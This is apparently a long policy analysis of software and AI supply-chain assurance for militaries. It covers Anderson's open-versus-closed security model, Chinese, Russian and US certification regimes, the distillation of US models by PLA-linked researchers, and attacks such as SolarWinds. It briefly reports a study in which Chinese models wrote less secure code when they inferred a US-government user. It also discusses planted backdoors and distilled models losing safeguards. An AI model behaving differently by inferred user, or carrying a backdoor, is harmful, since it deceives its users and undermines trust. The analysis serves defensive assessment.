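The withdrawal concerned availability, which means that a system is there when its users need it. Nobody alleged a problem with Fable 5's integrity, which would mean that someone had tampered with the system or planted something in it. Downloading a model greatly improves availability but helps less with integrity. An army can confirm that its copy matches the published file and never changes, but the publisher may have planted something in that file before release.

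Jake Sotiriadis, a retired US Air Force intelligence officer, argues in the Washington Examiner's *America's AI edge is trust* (2026) that a country running a Chinese model on its own servers no longer depends on Washington for access, but still depends on choices the developer made in training. He cites a Booz Allen study in which Chinese models wrote less secure code when they inferred that the user worked for the US government. He accepts that such findings do not prove anyone planted a backdoor.

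### Several vendors, mostly closed models

The US military has chosen competition among vendors, mostly without public code or downloadable weights. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, called it a mistake to have relied on one model, whatever the merits of the dispute with the company. He said he worried that a sole supplier might fall behind its rivals, which is a concern about performance rather than assurance.

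In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks. In *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (Breaking Defense, 2026), Michael calls open source "a new effort here at the department". One of the eight, the Nvidia-backed start-up Reflection, works on open models but had not yet released any, according to TechSpot. ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini in August on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for unclassified work. All three are commercial products. An official told Vincent that the aim was to prevent "AI vendor lock" (*Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, 2026).

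With several vendors, the department can bargain, switch, and compare two models' answers to the same question to find where they differ. It still cannot hire one company to retune another's closed model, so Dahlgren's sustainment problem remains for each product.

Competition may also limit the damage from an attack. Patt recommends many competing military AI projects without common platforms, so that an enemy who compromises one cannot bring down the rest. He accepts that this is less efficient than a central system. The protection also depends on which underlying components the projects share. The CrowdStrike outage hit competing companies at the same time because they had all installed the same security product.

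## The case that neither structure decides the matter

On the third view, ownership and openness matter only if they lead to more skilled testing, independent checking and repair. A ministry that owns a drone's manufacturer learns nothing about the drone until its inspectors start work, and making a code library public doesn't make it safer if nobody reads the code. A state can also get access without ownership, as Britain did when its specialists inspected Huawei's source code.

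Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, expressed this view mathematically in his 2002 paper *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*. Open-source developers said that public code helps users find and fix flaws, while sellers of closed software said that it helps attackers. Anderson showed that under certain assumptions both are right and the two effects cancel out.

### Anderson's model

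Suppose testers try out a program at random and fix each flaw as soon as they find it. They find and fix the most common flaws first. After a million hours, they will have removed most of the flaws that random use would trigger more than once in that time. The remaining flaws are rarer, so the wait for the next one keeps growing.

The argument goes as follows:

1. Give each flaw a rate r, the number of times per hour that random testing would trigger it. The chance that nobody has found it after T hours is e^(−rT).
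2. On average, the flaw then adds r × e^(−rT) to the rate at which new flaws appear. Common flaws add little because they are almost certainly gone, and very rare ones add little because they hardly ever turn up. Flaws with r close to 1/T add the most.
3. A large program has flaws of every degree of rarity. Adding up their contributions gives a total of about K/T. K stands for the initial quality of the code, and a higher K means worse code.

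The rate must fall at least roughly this fast because it never rises. T times the current rate therefore cannot exceed the number of flaws found so far, which cannot exceed the number the program started with. In an appendix, Anderson argues by analogy with thermodynamics that large programs stay close to such a limit over a wide range of T.

If K is 100, testers find one new flaw per 100 hours after 10,000 hours of work, and one per 200 hours after 20,000. They find about 69 more flaws each time the total testing time doubles.

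Now suppose that hiding the source code makes every flaw take λ times as long to find, with λ = 5. If the testers lacked the source code too, their 10,000 hours of testing found only as many flaws as 2,000 hours would have with it, so more flaws remain. Someone with the source code would find one every 20 hours. An attacker without it takes five times as long and finds one every 100 hours, the same rate as with open code. In symbols, the poorer testing raises the rate to λK/T, and the attacker's lack of source code divides it by λ, which leaves K/T.

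Anderson listed the assumptions more fully in a 2005 version, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*. There must be enough flaws for statistics to work, the flaws must be independent, people must find them at random, and someone must fix them immediately. He compared his result to a theorem in economics that all well-behaved auctions raise the same amount under ideal conditions. In practice, small differences in the rules helped the British and Danish governments raise huge sums from mobile-phone licences, while the Dutch and Austrians raised very little. The theorem is useful for identifying which conditions to examine, and Anderson wanted his result used in the same way.

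### When only the state's testers can see the code

A state can gain an advantage over attackers by giving its own testers the source code and hiding it from everyone else. The following comparison extends Anderson's model, using invented numbers for illustration.

Let T_s be the hours the state's testers have spent on a hidden program, and T_o the hours competent people have spent on a comparable open one. Attackers find flaws in the hidden program at a rate of K/(λT_s) and in the open one at K/T_o. Hiding the code therefore makes attacks harder only if λT_s exceeds T_o. In the table, K is 100 for both programs.

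| Case | λ | T_s (hours) | T_o (hours) | Attacker's wait for a flaw, hidden code | Attacker's wait, open code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some outside testing | 10 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 1,000 hours | 500 hours |
| Heavy outside testing | 10 | 10,000 | 500,000 | 1,000 hours | 5,000 hours |
| Some outside testing, hidden code stolen | 1 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 100 hours | 500 hours |
| Code stolen, but more state testing | 1 | 60,000 | 50,000 | 600 hours | 500 hours |

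Ten thousand hours is about six people working full time for a year. In the first case that is enough to beat five times as much outside work, but in the second it is far too little. The value of λ matters just as much, and ten may be too high, since Anderson cites an estimate of three to five for mature systems. At λ = 4, the state would lose the first comparison as well, by 400 hours to 500.

Even where the hidden program is better protected, it contains more flaws that a reader of the source could find. In the first case, such a reader would find one every 100 hours, compared with one every 500 hours in the open program. The hidden program's whole advantage comes from secrecy. A ministry may reasonably want that protection, but it cannot present it as evidence that the software is sound.

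Both testing times are also easy to overstate. The open program's testing time depends on what Anderson calls "the amount of scrutiny that it actually gets". Volunteers mostly fix failures that annoy them, and he doubted that they would study the smartcard drivers in Linux as closely as an enemy government might. Examiners paid by the hidden program's seller are often much worse at finding flaws than people who want to break the program. When the broadcaster Sky encrypted the channel that showed *Star Trek* in the early 1990s, students in Germany could no longer watch it legally, so they put considerable energy into breaking the system.

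Tens of thousands of customers may test a commercial vendor's new product before its release, a remedy that armies mostly lack. Anderson calculated that these customers' combined testing would soon outweigh that of the vendor's own staff, even if λ were 100. A military drone's targeting software has no such pool of customers to test it, so its T_s depends almost entirely on how many testers the state pays for.

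### Stolen code, unrepaired flaws and AI tools

A company can lose the secrecy of its source code without noticing. The American company F5 makes BIG-IP products, which manage and protect network traffic. F5 first detected on 9 August 2025 that intruders had broken in, according to Daily Security Review's *F5 Admits Hackers Stole BIG-IP Source Code and Undisclosed Vulnerabilities*. The intruders had taken part of the BIG-IP source code. In October CISA, the US cyber-defence agency, linked them to a nation state and warned that the code could give them a "technical advantage" in finding flaws and building attacks (quoted in FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01*, 2025).

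In the model, such a theft brings λ close to 1 for whoever has the code, while λ may stay high for honest outsiders. The third row of the table shows a tenfold drop in the attacker's wait. The state can recover only by doing more testing, as in the fourth row.

F5's intruders also took information about vulnerabilities that the company was still working on. Sistany (2026) argues in *After Cheap Discovery* that a list of confirmed but unrepaired flaws is worth more to an adversary than source code, because someone has already done the searching. Such a list grows whenever a company finds flaws faster than it repairs them.

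Time spent finding a flaw counts towards T_s only if somebody then fixes it. In the first row, suppose the state's testers find a flaw that turns up about once in 100 hours but leave it in place. Attackers, who are ten times slower, would find it about once in 1,000 hours, which is as often as they find all the other flaws combined. Their wait would therefore fall from 1,000 hours to 500, and the hidden program would lose the whole benefit of secrecy.

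Repairs are often slow. Sistany cites figures from the telecoms company Verizon showing that in 2025 organisations fully fixed 26% of the vulnerabilities that attackers were known to be using, down from 38% the year before. These figures cover installing fixes rather than writing them, but a drone without the fix is vulnerable in either case.

*Increased security through open source* (2008) argues that closed code hurts defenders more than attackers, because determined attackers can find flaws without the source but only the producer can release a repair. The objection is weaker when a state holds the code and can order a repair or make one itself. But a state may also have reasons to delay repairs. Anderson noted that the US government preferred to hear about flaws in some products first, so that its agencies could exploit them for a while. If a ministry leaves a flaw open for its spies,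 it cannot count the hours spent finding that flaw toward assurance.

AI tools affect λ and both testing times. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues gave AI agents twelve core components of Windows without the source code, and the agents found 146 previously unknown flaws. In April, Bruce Schneier had listed how well such tools would work on closed software as "Unknown No. 1" in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (Schneier on Security). The Windows experiment doesn't measure λ, since no agent received the source for comparison. But one agent found 37% fewer flaws without "symbols", the labels that link compiled code to the programmers' names for things, so hiding information still hindered it. *VulDec* (2026) also describes flaw detection as far more mature for source code than for compiled programs.

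The same tools can add to T_o. In *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* (2026), the company AISLE says it used them to find all twelve of the flaws in the encryption library OpenSSL that were announced in January 2026. A state can also raise T_s by running the tools on its secret code. If λ does shrink towards 1, the comparison will depend on who tests more and repairs what they find.

### Backdoors, bad code and other limits

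The model covers accidental flaws, not planted ones. An attacker who has planted a backdoor already knows where it is, so secrecy doesn't slow them. Random testing is also nearly useless against a well-made backdoor. If a secret code of 64 random bits is needed to trigger it, a tester who guesses will need about nine quintillion attempts on average. Examiners may still find the backdoor by other means, but K/T can't be used to predict how often they will succeed.

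Giving both programs the same K assumes that they started out equally good. In 2005, Anderson observed that Windows and Linux each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had perhaps ten to twenty times as many users. If the two had equally good code and testers, Windows should have been ten to twenty times more reliable. He inferred that Linux had better code, better testing or both. A state that replaces a mature foreign product with a new domestic one may gain secrecy but start with a worse K. New code also starts with no testing, so frequent updates keep a program from reaching a long T.

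People look for flaws in the places that interest them, so a program that seems reliable after one person's tests may quickly fail another's. The specialised processors that banks use to protect cash-machine PINs received little outside attention for many years. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more. This is an argument for independent examiners under any form of ownership, because a second team with different habits may find more flaws than the first would with extra time.

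Repairing a flaw also protects users only if an attacker would otherwise have found the same one. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) reports that earlier estimates put this rediscovery rate between 1% and 9%, though a later study put it higher. Anderson's extreme example is a system with a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours to find. An attacker needs only about 1,000 hours to find one of them. A defender who spends a million hours will find about a thousand, and the chance that these include the attacker's flaw is roughly one in a thousand. Testing cannot make such a system safe, whether a ministry or a large group of volunteers does it.

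That example also departs from the K/T rule, because testing hardly lowers the flaw rate. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) uses a more general rule in which the rate falls as C/T^α, where C is the initial rate and α describes how quickly the next flaw gets harder to find. Anderson's model is the case α = 1, the only one in which secrecy's effects on attackers and testers cancel exactly. When α is smaller, testing lowers the rate less and secrecy matters more. If α is ½ and λ is 10, attackers find flaws in closed code at about a third of the rate in open code, even when the testers also lacked the source. With these values, the hidden program would win in the second row of the table, because λ would need to exceed only √50, or about 7, instead of 50.

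### Does the flaw rate fall as predicted?

Nguyen and Massacci (2012), in *An Independent Validation of Vulnerability Discovery Models*, tested six mathematical models on 17 releases of Firefox, Chrome and Internet Explorer. They checked whether each model's curve fitted the monthly counts of vulnerabilities for each release in a public US database. Anderson's model failed for 16 releases and was inconclusive for the other, Internet Explorer 7. An S-shaped curve did best, in which discovery starts slowly, rises steadily, then levels off as people lose interest. Nguyen and Massacci concluded that finding vulnerabilities differs from finding ordinary bugs because people go looking for vulnerabilities.

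*M-STAR* (2018) also found no decline in the rate of reported vulnerabilities in a stable release of the Debian operating system and in the widely used packages PHP and OpenJDK. The rate was fairly steady and showed signs of rising.

These results count against using the model to predict flaws by calendar time, but Anderson's T is testing time. If the total hours of testing double every year, K/T predicts the same number of new flaws each year, which looks like no progress on a graph. A steady count could therefore mean that more people are searching, or that repairs barely reduce the number of flaws left. In the first case a state should pay for more testing, and in the second it should rely more on secrecy or on replacing the code. Telling the two cases apart requires a record of the hours worked as well as the published counts.

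### Comparisons of open and closed software

Schryen (2009), in *Security of Open Source and Closed Source Software*, compared published vulnerabilities in 17 packages. In half of the comparisons, the average time between disclosures was shorter for the open-source product, and in the rest there was no difference. For 14 of the 17 packages, the number of published vulnerabilities grew at a constant rate or a series of constant rates. Schryen found no significant difference in severity between open-source and closed-source vulnerabilities.

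More frequent disclosures could mean that the open products had more flaws, that more people were looking for flaws, or that closed vendors fixed some without announcing them. Anderson had long experience of vendors who kept quiet about flaws and released fixes only when publicity forced them to.

In a 2010 paper, Sam Ransbotham of Boston College found that attackers were more likely to exploit vulnerabilities in open-source software and made more attempts to do so, LinuxInsider reported. The attacks also spread sooner and reached more targets. This is evidence that public code helps attackers once a flaw is known, but it doesn't show how many flaws each kind of software has or how many defenders had already removed.

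Closed vendors also differ widely in how promptly they repair vulnerabilities. *A Quantitative Study of Security Bug Fixes of GitHub Repositories* (2020) summarises earlier research on how often companies had a repair ready on the day a vulnerability became public. Apple's rate varied between 0% and 65%, and Microsoft's between 30% and 90%. Both companies sold largely closed operating systems, so closed code cannot explain the gap between them. Their priorities and the staff they assigned to repairs are more likely explanations.

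None of these comparisons involved military software, and none could include unreported flaws. Anderson suggested a better test, which was to follow a program that had split into open and closed versions. Both would start from the same code, so K would be equal at first. Researchers would still need to know how much skilled testing each version received and which flaws its maintainers repaired.

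## How far China, Russia and the United States control their software in practice

Linux comes close to providing Anderson's test. Chinese and Russian companies modify its public code and sell national versions that their governments approve for sensitive work. The American armed forces get the same code from a mostly private market. The three countries have more in common than China and Russia imply when they present their versions as independent of foreign technology.

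| | China | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the suppliers? | The state owns the maker of the Kylin operating system, but private firms do much of the army's AI work | A private company makes Astra Linux, the leading Russian system | Nearly all are private |
| Who approves products? | Two state evaluation centres | FSTEC, a state security agency | Officials across the Pentagon, under common rules |
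| Where is the code? | On Gitee, a state-backed site, and on the American site GitHub | Vendors keep finished packages on their own servers | On public sites, with vetted copies in military repositories |
| What lies upstream? | Linux, PyTorch and a British chip architecture | Linux and Debian | Linux, PyTorch and thousands of small packages |
| Who supplies the military's AI models? | DeepSeek, Alibaba and other companies | Little public evidence | Several American companies |

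### China's approved lists

China's programme to replace foreign technology is called Xinchuang, short for a phrase meaning "information technology application innovation". Its early targets were Intel and AMD processors and Oracle databases. Government offices began buying Chinese substitutes faster around 2020, and the campaign spread to finance, energy and telecommunications after 2022, according to World Trade Scanner's *China Localises AI Chips*, a reproduction of a May 2026 South China Morning Post article. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that a secret 2022 directive, Document 79, required state-owned companies to replace the foreign software in their IT systems by 2027.

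Two Chinese state bodies tell buyers which products are acceptable: the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Centre (CNITSEC) and a body that specialises in protecting state secrets. CNITSEC issued a first list of processors, operating systems and databases on 26 December 2023, as Hsiao reported in *China unveiled secure list of CPU, OS, DMBS*. Companies submit products voluntarily, and products that pass the tests are added to the list, which government offices and the big state-owned companies use as a purchasing catalogue.

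In May 2026 the two centres added a category for AI chips, with certificates valid for three years. The category includes Huawei's Ascend 310 and 910, two chips from Alibaba and products from five smaller designers. Two prominent designers, Cambricon and Kunlunxin, are missing. An outsider can't tell whether their chips failed, are still under test or were never submitted.

Certifying a chip also does not establish how well AI software runs on it. In 2025 the Berlin institute MERICS described random, frequent crashes on Huawei's chips and blamed the immature software that connects AI models to the chips. An army that puts a vision model on an approved chip still has to test the two together.

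It is also unclear how far China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) has moved to domestic chips. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, saw such a shift in several hundred PLA tenders from 2025. Reuters reported in the Taipei Times (2025) that organisations linked to the PLA wanted and used Huawei chips, but it could not confirm the wider shift.

### Control differs by layer

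The main finding of MERICS's *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* is that Beijing spends most heavily on chips, leaves machine-learning frameworks to large technology companies and gives AI models much less direct support. The three phases of a national chip fund total 683 billion yuan, but Chinese chip designers still depended on the British company ARM's architecture and on Western design software.

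China has its own frameworks, including Baidu's PaddlePaddle and Huawei's MindSpore, but programmers mostly prefer PyTorch and TensorFlow, which were first developed in the United States. MERICS searched Gitee, a Chinese site for sharing code, and got more than 10,000 results for each of the American frameworks but only 684 for MindSpore, even though Huawei develops MindSpore there. Huawei has also joined the foundation that runs PyTorch and adds support for its own chips to it. Chinese engineers building the drone from the opening example would probably use PyTorch too.

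The Chinese industry ministry backed Gitee in 2020, partly so that China would have a code-sharing site if foreign ones became unavailable and partly to control what happens on it. Many Chinese programmers still prefer GitHub, which Microsoft owns, because the rest of the world uses it. Chinese programmers made up about 9% of GitHub's developers in 2024. The Chinese state can demand Gitee's logs but has no such power over GitHub.

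The Kylin operating system is the clearest case of state ownership. Its maker, Kylin Software, belongs to the state-owned group China Electronics, and the system runs in government offices, banks and the Chinese space programme. Wu (2025), writing for the technology site TechNode, reports more than 16 million installations and says the latest version, Kylin V11, uses version 6.6 of the Linux kernel. The kernel is the core of an operating system. It divides memory among programs and controls which of them may use the hardware, so a flaw in it can undermine all the software that runs on it.

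Thousands of developers around the world write the Linux kernel, which openEuler, a system that Huawei started and later gave to a Chinese open-source foundation, also uses. Nobody can take version 6.6 of the kernel away from its users, which gives China real protection against a foreign cut-off. But the Chinese state does not employ most of the people who wrote the code, and its engineers must either adopt the kernel project's fixes or write their own.

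### Certification in Russia

Russia's Federal Service for Technical and Export Control (FSTEC), which answers to the defence ministry, certifies products that protect information. A developer applies, an accredited laboratory tests the product against FSTEC's requirements, and a separate certification body reviews the results. There are six levels of trust, and systems that hold state secrets need one of the top three. Russia's approval rules are thus more detailed than state ownership would require, and they apply to private companies.

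One of these companies, Astra Group, sells Astra Linux, which derives from the international Linux distribution Debian. Astra Group's presentation *Astra Linux* puts the system's share of the Russian market at 76% but doesn't define that market. The company offers three levels of protection, named after the cities of Orel, Voronezh and Smolensk, and says customers can use the system for data classified up to top secret.

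Two of its protections go well beyond an ordinary office computer's:

- **Only signed programs run.** Before starting a program, the system checks that a trusted party signed it and that nobody has altered it since. An administrator can add or revoke trusted signers.
- **Subsystems have integrity labels.** A program with a low label cannot change parts of the system with a higher one. Even the administrator's account has the lowest label by default, so an attacker who takes it over does not control everything.

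These measures can stop an intruder's program or contain the damage it does. The signature check is weaker against a flaw or a backdoor in approved code. If Astra's engineers had unknowingly packaged and signed the backdoored version of XZ Utils, the check would have let it run.

### One flaw in Russian and American systems

FSTEC also keeps a public database of vulnerabilities. One entry, *BDU:2024-06045* (2024), concerns a function in the Linux kernel that prepares encryption keys for a computer's security chip. The function mishandles an error code. Someone who already has access to the machine could use this to crash it, but the flaw does not expose any data.

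The entry lists Debian, the American company Red Hat's Enterprise Linux, and the Russian systems RED OS, OSnova and several editions of Astra Linux. All the Russian products have numbers in the official register of Russian software. A product can therefore count as Russian for purchasing purposes and still contain the same mistake as an American one.

FSTEC directs readers to the kernel project's public repository for the fix. Each Russian vendor then has to build the fix into its product and distribute it. The kernel project announced the flaw in June 2024, and FSTEC listed it that August. The Astra bulletins the entry cites have numbers from March, April and December 2025. These dates show that a national version can add a long delay before a public fix reaches customers. Astra may handle dangerous flaws differently, since a company may reasonably postpone fixing a minor crash.

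The flaw affects early releases of kernel 6.6, the series Kylin V11 uses. The repair was public well before V11 came out, so Kylin's engineers could have included it from the start. If they did, they relied on the same upstream work as engineers in Moscow and at Red Hat.

Russia also contributes to the open-source code it uses. A research centre at the Institute for System Programming, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences, examines the Linux kernel with FSTEC's backing and help from Russian vendors. It sends fixes upstream, and many commits in the kernel's public history credit the institute's staff with finding a flaw. In Anderson's model, this work adds to the open program's testing time. It also benefits Red Hat's customers, including much of the American military.

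Russian contributions to the Linux kernel have not given Moscow authority over the project. In October 2024 the kernel's leaders removed about a dozen developers with Russian ties from the list of maintainers, citing legal compliance. Russian vendors can still copy the code, but their government cannot order the project to accept a fix or explain a change.

### Who supplies AI to the Chinese army

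If China controlled its military AI mainly through ownership, state firms would dominate the army's contracts. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the army published in 2023 and 2024. Of the 1,560 winners, it studies the 338 that had won at least twice.

Nearly three-quarters of these repeat winners reported no state ownership, and two-thirds of that group were founded after 2010. But 11 of the army's 15 most successful suppliers were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties.

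The study could not include secret contracts, which probably cover the most sensitive systems. McFaul and colleagues also relied on companies' own accounts of who owns them, and they expect that many "private" firms have informal or hidden ties to the state. Informal ties are less useful for assurance than formal authority, because an official with influence over a company may get favours from it without getting complete build records.

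Private firms appear to be stronger still in work with large language models. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports that they won most of the army's contracts for tools that use the Chinese model DeepSeek, and suggests that they may react faster than state-owned companies. Anyone can download DeepSeek's weights, so a contractor competes mainly on how quickly it can fit the model into a working product.

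One of the biggest contracts went to Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology, a company with 266 employees in a coal-mining region. Jamestown describes it as the only wholly private firm in the Xinchuang framework. It had clearance for classified projects, used Huawei chips and said that Xi Jinping had reviewed its products three times. In February 2026 the army banned it from military contracts for a year for submitting falsified documents in a bid.

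In *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (The Diplomat, 2026), Charles Sun argues that the army's short deadlines favour quick private firms but also tempt them to exaggerate what they can do. A purge has meanwhile removed more than 100 senior officers, many of them in connection with corrupt procurement, and Sun thinks this has weakened the offices that should check such claims. He concludes that private firms deliver most of China's military AI. That goes further than the data from McFaul and colleagues, in which state-linked suppliers still rank highest.

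100 Trust had passed the checks meant to establish that it was reliable, so the case is evidence against treating approval as assurance. The army also used a central power when it excluded the company from every branch of the armed forces with one notice. It did not say in the notice that the company's software was faulty, and the false documents may have concerned something else.

### Chinese models and their American teachers

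China's army wants to use commercial models for more than paperwork. One tender was for a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. A November 2026 report by two committees of the US House of Representatives describes plans to run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen in a command system. It also found that the army was interested in running these and other Chinese models on isolated networks for software development (*China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026)).

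Running a model on an isolated network does not reveal how the developer trained it. Beijing could order DeepSeek or Alibaba to hand over the data and the training code, an option that a foreign user lacks. The House committees found that people linked to a military cyber-intelligence unit had visited the headquarters of the AI company Zhipu several times, most recently in August. Nobody has disclosed what they discussed, so the visits are not evidence of an audit.

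Some models also derive from a source that Beijing cannot inspect. In distillation, developers put many questions to a strong model and train a smaller one on the answers. The smaller model can run on a drone or an ordinary server. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, which found that researchers linked to the army use distillation widely, sometimes with American models as the source.

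Researchers in PLA Unit 96941, a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit, wanted a model that could work with sensitive source code, but considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. They therefore trained a Chinese model that could run entirely inside military networks, using summaries of software code written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a system that monitors social media.

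The resulting models run on Chinese computers under Chinese control, and neither OpenAI nor the US government can switch them off. But their behaviour depends partly on answers from models whose training the Chinese army has never seen. If GPT-3.5 regularly misdescribed a certain kind of code, a model trained on its answers may have learned the same mistake. Anthropic says a distilled model can also lose the original's safeguards.

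China rejects American accusations about distillation and says that American firms do similar things. The papers mostly describe research, and they don't establish that a model distilled from an American one is in service. Distillation still exposes a gap in Xinchuang. CNITSEC's lists have categories for processors, operating systems, databases and AI chips, none of which covers a trained model or the data used to train it. A system could use approved products in every listed category and still contain a model of unknown origin.

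### Central rules in an American market

The Pentagon owns few of its software suppliers, but it has been building a central screening system that their products must pass through. Iron Bank, the repository found to contain fast-glob, is an early part of that system. It stores containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run. Engineers "harden" a container by removing unnecessary parts, scanning the rest for known flaws and signing the result.

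The next step was to list software components in a software bill of materials (SBOM). The U.S. Army's *Software Bill of Materials Policy* (2024) applied to current and future programmes on five purchasing routes, from urgent buys to business software. In May 2025 the Pentagon launched Software Fast Track to speed up its approvals. The Stack's *Pentagon CIO launches sprint to slash software procurement friction* reported that a company could voluntarily submit an SBOM produced by a third party, together with an independent assessment, in the hope of a quicker decision.

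The Department of War's *SWFT RFI Combined Summary* reports that companies asked about the plan were overwhelmingly willing to supply software bills of materials (SBOMs), but differed on whether they or a third party should produce them. The choice matters because a seller has a reason to leave out an embarrassing component.

The rules for the rest of the federal government then loosened. Since 2022 the White House budget office had let each agency decide whether to require an SBOM. In January 2026 it also withdrew the requirement that suppliers attest to secure development practices, so each agency now decides that too.

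By contrast, the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since 8 September, requires machine-readable evidence for all software on the department's networks, covering what it contains, how its makers built it and how secure it is. The software bill of materials (SBOM) must list every third-party component, including components of components. The instruction also sets up the "enterprise digital arsenal", a shared catalogue of approved development platforms, cloud services and reusable code.

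A team would take a component from the catalogue and build its product in an automated pipeline that records each step. Officials elsewhere in the department should then accept that record instead of repeating the assessment. This saves a great deal of work, but an assessor's mistake can spread to every programme that relies on the record. The instruction requires periodic independent government tests, which might catch some of these mistakes.

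The review process allows software from the public ecosystem. Teams should use free open-source software before they buy a commercial alternative, as long as they first consider risks including who maintains the component, how quickly they repair it, and whether an adversary might own, fund, contribute to or control the project. Reviewers must also distinguish open-source projects run by established foundations from those controlled by one person or a small group.

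Fast-glob would raise questions on two of these points, because it has only one maintainer, who lives in Russia. The instruction lets reviewers decide whether to reject such a package, and they may weigh the same facts differently. This discretion is probably wise, because a ban on packages with a single maintainer would exclude about half of the most popular JavaScript packages.

A large exception covers research and early prototypes until the software enters formal acquisition or operational use. Much military AI begins as a prototype, so a team may have to reconstruct the origins of its code and training data years after the work began. Programmes can also request exemptions. The instruction is only three months old, so its requirements are not yet evidence of what programmes do.

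### AI as author and as component

AI tools now write much of the code that these systems have to check. The instruction treats such code as "unverified input". Developers must review it as they would a person's work, and a human must approve any AI-made change to functions critical for security or safety. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, points out that staff could be held responsible if things go wrong.

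Human approval is a weak safeguard if the reviewer has too many changes to read carefully, and the instruction doesn't limit how many a reviewer can be given. The same section requires teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. If a coding model is later found to insert a particular flaw, the department could look up which programs it helped to write.

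Lugo and Davis reviewed the Pentagon's purchasing rules as they stood in November 2025 and found a related gap for AI inside the product. The core rules gave weak guidance or none on when to retrain a model and what to do when its performance declines in new conditions. The September instruction fills part of this gap by requiring teams to set measurable benchmarks for each AI capability, check them before deployment and monitor them afterwards. The record of origins it requires covers models that help to make software, but does not clearly extend to the images and labels used to train a drone's vision system.

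The United States has a gap similar to China's missing category for models, because American buyers may not know whose model a product contains. The House committees want a standard that would let buyers identify the model, so that federal contractors and operators of critical infrastructure can avoid Chinese ones.

The Pentagon gets its AI models from private companies, and its dispute with Anthropic shows that its control over them is far-reaching but slow. Asia Times cites the scholar Michael Gregory, who writes that the armed forces kept using Claude to help choose bombing targets in Iran after the administration had banned it. The article concludes that American and Chinese military power both depend on mobilising private companies. The two governments differ much more in what they can demand from a company in private than in who builds their software.

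### Is a filter an advantage?

None of the three countries has complete central control of its software, so none can show what such control would do for assurance. Instead, officials decide which versions of mostly shared code may enter sensitive systems. China applies this screening to the widest range of products, Russia certifies products in formal tiers, and the Pentagon now demands the most detailed evidence on paper. If Astra Linux or Kylin turned out to have fewer backdoors than Western systems, that would be an argument for screening code rather than for having the state write it.

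Non-state organizations also filter software. Debian keeps most new versions out of its stable releases and adds fixes to the old ones, and Red Hat sells a similar service. A ministry's filter is an advantage only if it adds something to theirs. The ministry could use intelligence about contributors, pay for deeper examination of the code, as Russia does with the Linux kernel, or make every unit install the version that passed.

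Delaying updates can protect an army's software. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a ministry holds every update for 60 days. One update in 10,000 contains a planted backdoor, and outsiders discover half of these backdoors within 60 days. One update in ten repairs a vulnerability. Over 20,000 updates, the delay keeps out one of two backdoors and leaves the army without 2,000 repairs for 60 days each. One backdoor in an army's operating system could easily be worse than 2,000 ordinary flaws, but attackers can read the published repairs to learn which flaws the army has not yet fixed.

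A ministry can improve this trade-off by releasing urgent repairs at once and delaying new features. This requires staff who can tell the two apart and spot a backdoor hidden in a supposed repair. The protection from waiting also depends on other users in the open ecosystem installing the new version first and examining it.

Each private change reduces this benefit. Astra distributes its own builds of the kernel, and Debian's users will not run into faults that exist only in those builds. Astra's engineers must find those faults themselves or send their changes upstream, where others can test them. The filter is therefore most useful when it stays close to the public code and adds further checks, which is roughly what the Russian research centre does.

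The published record is a poor basis for judging how well any of these screening processes work, because China's lists and Russia's certificates record the products that passed. Better evidence would be a count of what examiners refused or repaired, with the reasons and how long users stayed on the old version while they waited.

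## Where supply-chain attacks have entered

Attacks and outages reveal some failures that approval lists leave out. In each case, a ministry deciding about its drone can usefully ask whether a state with power over the supplier would have prevented the failure, found it sooner or made the damage worse.

### Trusted vendors

SolarWinds, a Texas company, made a program called Orion that many US government offices used to monitor their networks. Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service broke into the company as early as January 2019, according to HSToday. The intruders added malicious code to Orion during the build. SolarWinds then signed the altered software and sent it out as an ordinary update in the spring of 2020, so customers who checked the signature found it genuine.

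SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers received the update, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The Russians used it to spy on a much smaller group, including nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, according to The Washington Times (2021). FireEye, a private security company, found the operation in November 2020 while investigating a break-in to its own network. Senator Mark Warner, then chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that "the multibillion-dollar U.S. government cybersecurity enterprise" had missed it, as had everyone else.

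The US government already had considerable power over what its agencies bought and how they managed it, but the agencies had made little use of that power. In December 2020, GAO reported that none of 23 civilian agencies had fully adopted a set of basic practices for managing supply-chain risk. After the attack, only nine agencies could say with confidence whether the intruders had been active in their networks, according to SC Media.

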